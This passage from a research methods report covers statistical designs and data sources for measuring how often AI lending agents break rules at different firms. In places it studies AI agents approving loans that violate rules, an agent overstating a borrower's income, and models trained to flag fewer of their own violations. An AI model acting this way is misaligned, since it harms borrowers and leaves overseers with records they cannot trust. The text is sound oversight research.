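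The study analysed the errors with a crossed random-effects model. This method treats the AI models as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies, instead of estimating a constant for each model. It does the same for prompts, lessons, aspects of teaching and their combinations. "Crossed" means that every model rated every lesson on every aspect with every prompt.

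The choice of model alone accounted for 7% of the variation in error, and the choice of prompt for 2%. Another 4% came from errors that the models shared when judging a particular aspect of a particular lesson. A further 19% came from model-specific errors on those judgements.

Averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors and leaves the shared ones. The reliability of the average is

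reliability = S ÷ (S + M/n + P/k + E/(nk))

where S is the variance of the shared error on each judgement, M the part specific to a model, P the part specific to a prompt (2%), and E the remainder (24%). The number of models is n and the number of prompts is k. With three prompts, the rounded percentages give these results:

| Number of models | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
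| Reliability | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Hardy and Kim's own figure for 16 models is 0.66, which they consider adequate because it is close to a target of 0.65 for ratings of this kind. Reaching 0.80 would require about 80 models. A lender could collect similar data by running old applications through many models, but its ordinary records would seldom show more than one model's decision on each application.

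Hardy and Kim suggest that common pretraining, the stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, explains much of the shared error. Their study did not vary pretraining, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They also acknowledge that the shared error includes mistakes in the value-added scores. If a good teacher's score is too low by chance, every model that rates her highly will seem wrong. Similarly, if an auditor wrongly marks a loan as a violation, every model that would have approved it will look worse.

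The study used only three prompts, and its 95% interval for the prompts' share of the variation runs from 0% to 58%. With so few prompts, the interval would be very wide even if none ever caused large errors, though Hardy and Kim interpret the high upper end as a sign that some prompts can occasionally cause them.

### Methods for small numbers of groups

A researcher who uses cluster-robust standard errors, as Bertrand and Schoar did, has to decide how to group records into clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) advises against using clusters smaller than the level at which the treatment varies. Training varies between models, so each cluster should contain all the records for one model, or for one developer if its models are related. Clustering by lender would make the evidence about training look far too strong.

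The method depends on having many clusters of similar size. MacKinnon and colleagues say that 20 clusters can be enough in very favourable cases, while 200 can be too few in others. The method can fail when one cluster is much larger than the rest. In simulations where one of 201 clusters held half the data, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time. One popular AI model could dominate a study in the same way. The method can also fail when few clusters have the trait being studied. If only one model had received special training, the standard error for the effect of that training could be less than a fifth of its correct size, and adding more models without the training would not help.

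The wild cluster bootstrap is often more accurate. It works as follows:

1. Fit the regression on the assumption that the training has no effect, and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each model, and reverse the sign of all its residuals if the coin lands tails.
3. Add these residuals to the predictions to make an artificial dataset, and calculate the t-statistic for the effect of the training.
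4. Repeat many times, and count how often the artificial t-statistic is larger than the real one.

With six models, there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible artificial datasets. Webb proposed using six multipliers instead of two, which raises the number to 46,656, but these all still come from the same six models. When very few models have the trait, the method is usually too cautious. With only one, it may almost never detect an effect.

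Conley and Taber developed a method for cases where only one or a few groups receive a treatment. Suppose a developer retrains one model in July, and violations at the firms using it rise by 5 per 1,000 decisions. The researcher calculates the July change for every model that was not retrained and counts how many changed by at least as much. If none of 19 such models did, the p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. With fewer than 19 comparison models, the p-value can't be as low as 0.05.

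This method assumes that the retrained model's violation rate would normally fluctuate about as much as the other models' rates. If the retrained model has only 10 users and the others have thousands, its rate will fluctuate more by chance, and the test will produce too many false positives. If it has far more users than the others, the test may miss a real effect.

Permutation tests don't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but MacKinnon and colleagues note that they aren't always exact, contrary to common belief. They are exact if the labels were assigned at random, but developers don't choose training methods at random. Developers that reward finished tasks may also do less safety testing. Because models from the same developer are related, the researcher should shuffle developers instead of models if one developer made all three rewarded models and another made the other three.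 There are then only two arrangements, with equally large gaps in opposite directions, so the two-sided p-value is always 1.

A hierarchical model assumes that the effects of individual AI models come from a common distribution, whose average may depend on how the AI models were trained. Standard software can fail to fit a hierarchical model when there are few AI models. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tried to let several effects vary between AI models but got singular fits, a sign that there was too little data to estimate so many separate variances.

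A Bayesian version avoids this failure by starting from a prior, which describes the values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. Hardy and Kim used a prior for each standard deviation that puts half the probability below about 1.9 and 95% below about 8. This is wide for their standardised scores, but for violations per 1,000 decisions it would be a strong claim that models seldom differ much. With hundreds of models the data would outweigh a poor prior, but with five the prior could largely determine the answer. The researcher should therefore publish the prior, explain it in the units of the outcome and show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

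### Whether snapshots count as extra models

Counting each snapshot as a separate model overstates the sample size when snapshots from the same developer behave similarly. Four developers with five snapshots each would provide 20 observations. If the violation rates of one developer's snapshots have a correlation of 0.9, its five snapshots are equivalent to about 1.1 independent models, and all 20 are equivalent to about 4. With a correlation of 0.5, all 20 are equivalent to about 7. These totals assume that the developers are independent of each other.

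The true correlation for misconduct is unknown, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. Chen's figures suggest that models from the same family are only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different families. Hossain and colleagues trained the same small model twice, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two copies' errors had a correlation of less than 0.4, but adding the second copy to the group of judges raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. In Facchini's audits, the preference for elite universities persisted in every successor model, although its size changed.

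Extra snapshots are most useful when the trait differs within a family. Biologists face a similar problem because related species inherit many of the same features. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes Felsenstein's 1985 solution of analysing differences between relatives instead of treating each species as independent. An AI researcher could look for developers that began rewarding finished tasks between one snapshot and the next. Within each family, subtracting the earlier snapshot's violations from the later one's removes the effect of whatever the two share.

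If violations rose in each of five such families, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2 ÷ 2⁵, or 0.06. With six families it would be 0.03. New snapshots usually differ in other ways too, so the researcher should compare the changes in violations with those in families whose developers released a new snapshot without introducing the rewards.

If the trait never changes within a family, the researcher could add a random effect for each family, but this may not remove all the dependence. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that the same approach for human languages ignores the structure within a family, where some languages are much more closely related than others. A snapshot that a developer made by further training the previous one is probably more closely related to it than a snapshot trained from scratch would be. Distillation can also link models from different developers.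 To account for these links, a researcher would need to know how each model was made, but Kim and colleagues could not consistently find even the base architecture of commercial models.

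## Data linking named models to firms' conduct

All of these methods need records of which model each firm used, what incentives the firm set, and how often the model broke rules there. No public dataset appears to contain all three. Some sources name the model and others record misconduct, but they seldom cover the same firms.

### The smallest useful file

The researcher doesn't need every loan file. One row for each combination of lender, month, model version and task would be enough. A row might look like this:

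| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Firm | Lender 0417 |
| Month | July 2026 |
| Model version | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Task | Approving mortgages for self-employed applicants |
| Decisions by the agent | 5,000 |
| Incentives | Target of 4,000 approvals a month; staff bonus tied to the target; a person reviews one approval in ten |
| Files audited | 200, chosen at random |
| Violations found | 3 |

Three violations in 200 files is a rate of 15 per 1,000. The auditor has to choose the files at random, apply the same checks at every lender and, if possible, not know which model made the decision. The lender's ID code has to stay the same after a merger or name change, or the researcher will count one lender as two.

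*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it for. Castellacci argues that researchers should study each application of AI separately, because one firm may have many. If a lender approves loans with one model and writes advertisements with another, a record that lists both models under the lender's name won't show which one approved the loans.

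### Which sources name the model

| Source | Is the firm identified? | Detail about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise accounts | Yes, within OpenAI | One developer's product |
| Microsoft Azure usage records | Yes, within Microsoft | Named model, by day |
| OpenRouter's public pages | Some large apps only | Named model |
| Ramp's payment records | Yes, within Ramp | Vendor |
| US Census Bureau survey | Yes, within the Bureau | "AI" |
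| Annual reports | Yes | "AI", sometimes the vendor |
| Lists of data sub-processors | Yes | Usually the vendor |
| Public code on GitHub | The project, not always the firm | Exact model identifier |
| US federal AI inventory | Yes, by agency | Type of AI, sometimes the vendor |

OpenAI's researchers have shown how to join usage records to outside data. Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to Compustat, a database of company accounts, in three steps:

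1. They matched accounts to companies' stock-market tickers, partly with the help of a language model.
2. They drew a random sample of the matched accounts, to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business.
3. They assigned each week of use to the company's financial year and added up the weeks.

This matched 534 companies, but Compustat had no suitable accounts for 50 of them, and another 67 had used the product only after their latest available accounts. That left 417 companies and 521 company-years, or little more than one year of use per company.

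The comparison group was 11,784 public companies with no matching ChatGPT Enterprise account. Chatterji and colleagues removed known customers of other OpenAI products, but the remaining companies may still use rivals' models or access ChatGPT in other ways. If the "non-adopters" included some lenders that used Claude and some that used no AI, the difference in conduct between adopters and non-adopters would not measure the effect of any particular model.

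The link also excludes use through the API, which lets a firm's own software call a model. A lender would probably run its loan agents this way. The published measures are counts of messages, users and text generated, with no breakdown by model version.

Anthropic has published research on the use of its own models, and Microsoft on the use of its Copilot assistant. Demirer and colleagues point out that it is hard to compare models across developers when each developer studies only its own data. Their Azure data come closest to what the design needs. They record each customer's industry and how much text the customer sent to and received from each model on each day from July 2023 to June 2025. But they cover only models that Microsoft hosted and a selected group of customers, and they contain no information about conduct.

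OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues also studied, offers many more models but reveals less about who uses them. It lists the 20 largest users of each model and all the models each of those users calls. Apps get a 1% discount for letting OpenRouter count their use in its rankings, but according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), some don't allow it to display their data. Developers also test unreleased models there under false names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared as "Optimus Alpha", so a researcher who took the labels literally would have recorded a switch between two models when only the name had changed.

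### Sources that name only the vendor

Payment records cover more firms in less detail. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses, and separates subscriptions from spending on coding agents and API use. The records show when a firm first paid Anthropic, but not when it switched from one Claude model to another. If a firm buys Claude through Amazon, the payment may appear only as a bill from Amazon.

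In early 2026, Ramp found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. Payment data can't show which developer's model did which work at those firms. The data may also miss large contracts. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that its biggest customers don't pay by credit card. Ramp has since changed its method to capture more of this spending, and that change could account for part of any jump in its figures.

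Government surveys represent ordinary firms better, but they ask only about "AI", not about particular models. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025, 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by late April 2026 the figure was 19.8%, as Yu and colleagues report. Some of that rise is real growth, but Castellacci cites a separate survey that found 7% with the narrow wording and 17% with the broad one.

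Companies sometimes name their AI suppliers in annual reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed British companies. In 2025, 65.5% of reports mentioned AI, but only 19.2% mentioned a supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, while 65 reports referred to an outside supplier without naming it.

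Press releases and news articles can fill some gaps. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) collects public statements about who supplies whom, such as the data company Snowflake's announcement that its customers could use Google's Gemini 3. It dates that announcement to January 2025, months before Google released Gemini 3, so the year is probably wrong. Researchers need to check dates against the original documents, because an error like this would lead them to assign a firm's change of model to the wrong period.

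Software companies that handle personal data often publish lists of sub-processors, the outside companies that process the data for them. Archived copies of these lists can show roughly when a company added Anthropic or dropped OpenAI, but usually not which model it used. Kim's study of retirements used public code, which gives exact model identifiers and dates, but few lenders publish their code.

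A firm's own logs would be the best source, but even these may be scattered. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes firms whose records of AI use are spread over up to four vendors' systems, with no consistent measure across them.

### What public registers contain

Government agencies have to disclose more than companies do. The US federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. However, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes fields for the vendor's name and the type of AI but not for the model or its version. FedScoop reports that the 2025 guidance added the vendor field but dropped contract numbers, which researchers could have used to look up purchases.

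Many agencies leave the vendor field blank. AI Analytics' *Federal AI inventory · Companion register* counts 115 high-impact systems with a vendor's name and 330 without one. Agencies may have built some of the 330 themselves, but a blank field doesn't show whether they did.

Individual systems are also hard to follow from year to year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, had to match entries by their titles and descriptions, because the 2024 file had no identifiers and those in the other years used different formats. They matched 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. OMB requires agencies to give each use a unique identifier and never reuse it, but lets them delete the identifiers from the public version. Publishing the identifiers would make the inventory much more useful with almost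 no extra work.

The inventory has some information about oversight, which is one of a firm's incentives. Agencies must report on monitoring, staff training and appeals, but only for deployed systems that they classify as high-impact. Their classifications are inconsistent. Two agencies listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, in the 2025 inventory, but only one classified it as high-impact. The 2025 version also dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, so researchers can no longer use the inventory to compare agencies on this.

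The most common systems receive the least scrutiny. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file on commercial AI, which gives no details about each use. Britain's register follows the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which covers tools that public bodies use in decisions affecting the public. According to Castellacci, the register held only 141 records in August 2026, and researchers have to open them one at a time.

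### Where misconduct is recorded

Companies rarely admit to harm from AI in their annual reports. Jaworski and Sutton's classifier flagged possible incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports. They read the flagged passages and found that only four reports described harm AI had caused. They think this reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen, and they suggest looking at enforcement records, incident databases and lawsuits.

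Enforcement records name the firm and describe what it did, but regulators choose whom to investigate and may take years to finish. A lender might change models several times before a case about the first one becomes public. Regulators may also investigate firms more closely if they use a notorious model, which would make the model's record look even worse.

Complaints arrive faster but capture only the harms that customers notice. A borrower whom the agent wrongly refused may complain, but one who received a loan that the rules should have blocked has little reason to, at least until the payments become unaffordable. Complaints would therefore miss most of the violations in the lender example.

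Recalls are more useful for products such as cars and medical devices because they usually identify the affected version. But a recall is a decision about a whole product, so it doesn't give a rate of violations, and a batch of bad loans has no equivalent.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, which favours famous companies and unusual harms. Some governments now require reports, but mostly from developers and about severe events. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An agent's approval of a loan without proof of income would not meet the California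 law's definition of such an incident.

The AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. These reports would relate more closely to a lender's conduct, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems. The reports would also cover only serious incidents, so they wouldn't show how many decisions went well.

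Audits are the best measure because they can cover both good and bad decisions. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, already requires them to check a random sample of their loans after closing. If lenders also recorded which model had approved each loan, these checks could supply much of the data needed. But each lender does its own checks, so an outside auditor would need to repeat some to see whether lenders apply the same standard.

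### Models that report their own errors

Without random audits, a more honest model may appear to behave worse. Suppose model A flags half of its own violations, model B flags none, and staff find one in five of the violations that the models don't flag. The firm would then know about 60% of A's violations but only 20% of B's.

| Violations per 1,000 decisions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10 | 16 |
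| Flagged by the model | 5 | 0 |
| Found by staff | 1 | 3.2 |
| Recorded | 6 | 3.2 |

Model A commits fewer violations but has almost twice as many on record. If lenders chose models by these records, they would pick the worse one, and developers would have a reason to train their models to flag less.

Differences in detection between firms are easier to handle. If two lenders each commit 10 violations under model A and 16 under model B, but one finds all of them and the other finds half, the recorded gap between the models is 6 at the first lender and 3 at the second. Both lenders still record 1.6 times as many violations under model B as under model A, so on a logarithmic scale the firm effect absorbs the second lender's poorer detection. This adjustment fails if a lender improves its logs in the same month as it changes models.

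Reporting habits can strongly affect a record, as the federal inventory shows. Das and colleagues compared answers about the same systems in 2024 and 2025, including whether each system needed a security approval. Of 110 answers that newly appeared, 105 came from the Department of Justice. Of 89 that disappeared, 84 came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. A researcher who treated these as changes in the systems would mostly be measuring changes in how two departments filled in the form.

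Random audits also show how many violations the ordinary records miss. If auditors find 50 violations by model A and the lender had already recorded 30 of them, the lender's records capture about 60% of that model's violations. The researcher can estimate this share for each model and use it to correct the recorded violation rates, as long as the auditors don't rely on the model's own flags to find violations.

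### How many decisions the study needs

A study should be large enough to detect a gap that matters. Suppose the true rates are 10 violations per 1,000 decisions with model A and 16 with model B. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study would detect a real gap of this size four times in five, and would report a gap one time in twenty if none existed. If all decisions are independent, the number needed for each model is

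7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.010 and 0.016, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level. The answer is about 5,600 decisions for each model.

Decisions at the same lender tend to be alike, so the researcher multiplies the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of audited decisions per lender and ρ is the correlation between decisions at the same lender. With 200 decisions per lender and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 10.95. Each group then needs about 61,000 decisions, from some 306 lenders.

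Auditing more files at each lender helps less than adding lenders:

| Files audited per lender | Lenders per group, correlation 0.01 | Lenders per group, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 167 | 386 |
| 200 | 84 | 306 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 285 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 280 |

For events this rare, even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between lenders. Their true rates would have a standard deviation of about 25 per 1,000 around an average of 13, so a few very bad lenders would account for many of the violations. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 11 per 1,000. The researcher could run a small pilot study to see which correlation is closer before paying for the full audit.

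These numbers apply when different lenders use the two models. A study that follows lenders switching from one model to the other can need far fewer lenders, because comparing each lender with itself removes the effect of its lasting habits. If those habits accounted for all of the 0.05 correlation, about 27 switching lenders would be enough, with 200 audited files under each model. If a quarter of the correlation came from temporary conditions that differ before and after the switch, the study would need about 100 switching lenders. The study would also need lenders that kept their models, to estimate the period effect.

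At half an hour per file, auditing two groups of 306 lenders would take about 61,000 hours, or roughly 35 years of one person's work. The study of 100 switching lenders would take 20,000 hours, not counting the comparison lenders. Few academic researchers could pay for either audit, which is a good reason to build on checks that lenders already have to make.

### Who could build the file

Developers know the most about the models. They can date every update, including unannounced ones, and see which API customers it affected. A developer might want to show that a customer's targets caused a scandal, but the same data could show that the developer's model was to blame. The developer could also choose which results to publish. Customers might object to their supplier studying their misconduct. One developer's records also allow comparisons only among its own models.

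Cloud companies can observe the use of several developers' models and, as Azure's records show, track it by customer and day. They could sell better advice on which model suits which task. But a cloud company that also develops or invests in models has a stake in the result, and it would need audit findings from its customers, who have little reason to share them.

Insurers have a direct interest in which models their policyholders use, because a flaw in one popular model could lead many of them to make claims at once, and the insurer can't spread that risk across them. An insurer could ask for model versions and audit results when a firm renews its policy, and charge less for a good record. But the discount would give the firm a reason to hide violations, and the firm could move to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Claims are also a poor measure of conduct because most violations never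 lead to one.

Regulators are best placed to collect conduct data because they can require the same audit from every lender. They would learn whether to press a developer or a lender for changes, but they would have to pay for the work and persuade lenders that it was worth the burden. American mortgage lenders already have to report most applications to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Their reports include the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and the name of any automated underwriting system, so adding a field for the AI model would be a modest change. The ratio could reveal loans above a lender's 40% cap, but not loans made without proof of income. It also comes from the lender's own figures, so an agent that overstated a borrower's income would appear to have followed the cap.

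A statistical agency could join audits from a regulator with model versions from developers or cloud companies, so no single supplier would need to hold both. Each supplier would send the lender's legal identifier to the agency, which would replace it with a code before any researcher saw the file.

Governments already give researchers access to confidential tax and wage records in this way. At the US Census Bureau's secure research centres, it works roughly as follows:

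1. The researcher explains why the project needs confidential records, and the agencies that own the records decide whether to approve it.
2. The researcher passes a background check and swears to protect the data, with prison as a possible penalty for disclosure.
3. The researcher analyses the records on the government's computers and can't take copies away.
4. Officials check every table and estimate before it leaves, to make sure that nobody could use it to identify a person or firm.

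The last step would need a different rule for AI. Wage studies can hide individual employers among thousands of others, but a study that compares 20 models is of little use unless it names them. Developers would have to accept potentially embarrassing results, while the lenders stayed anonymous. If one lender accounted for most of the decisions made with a specialised model, publishing the model's violation rate would also reveal that lender's conduct, so the officials would have to withhold the rate.
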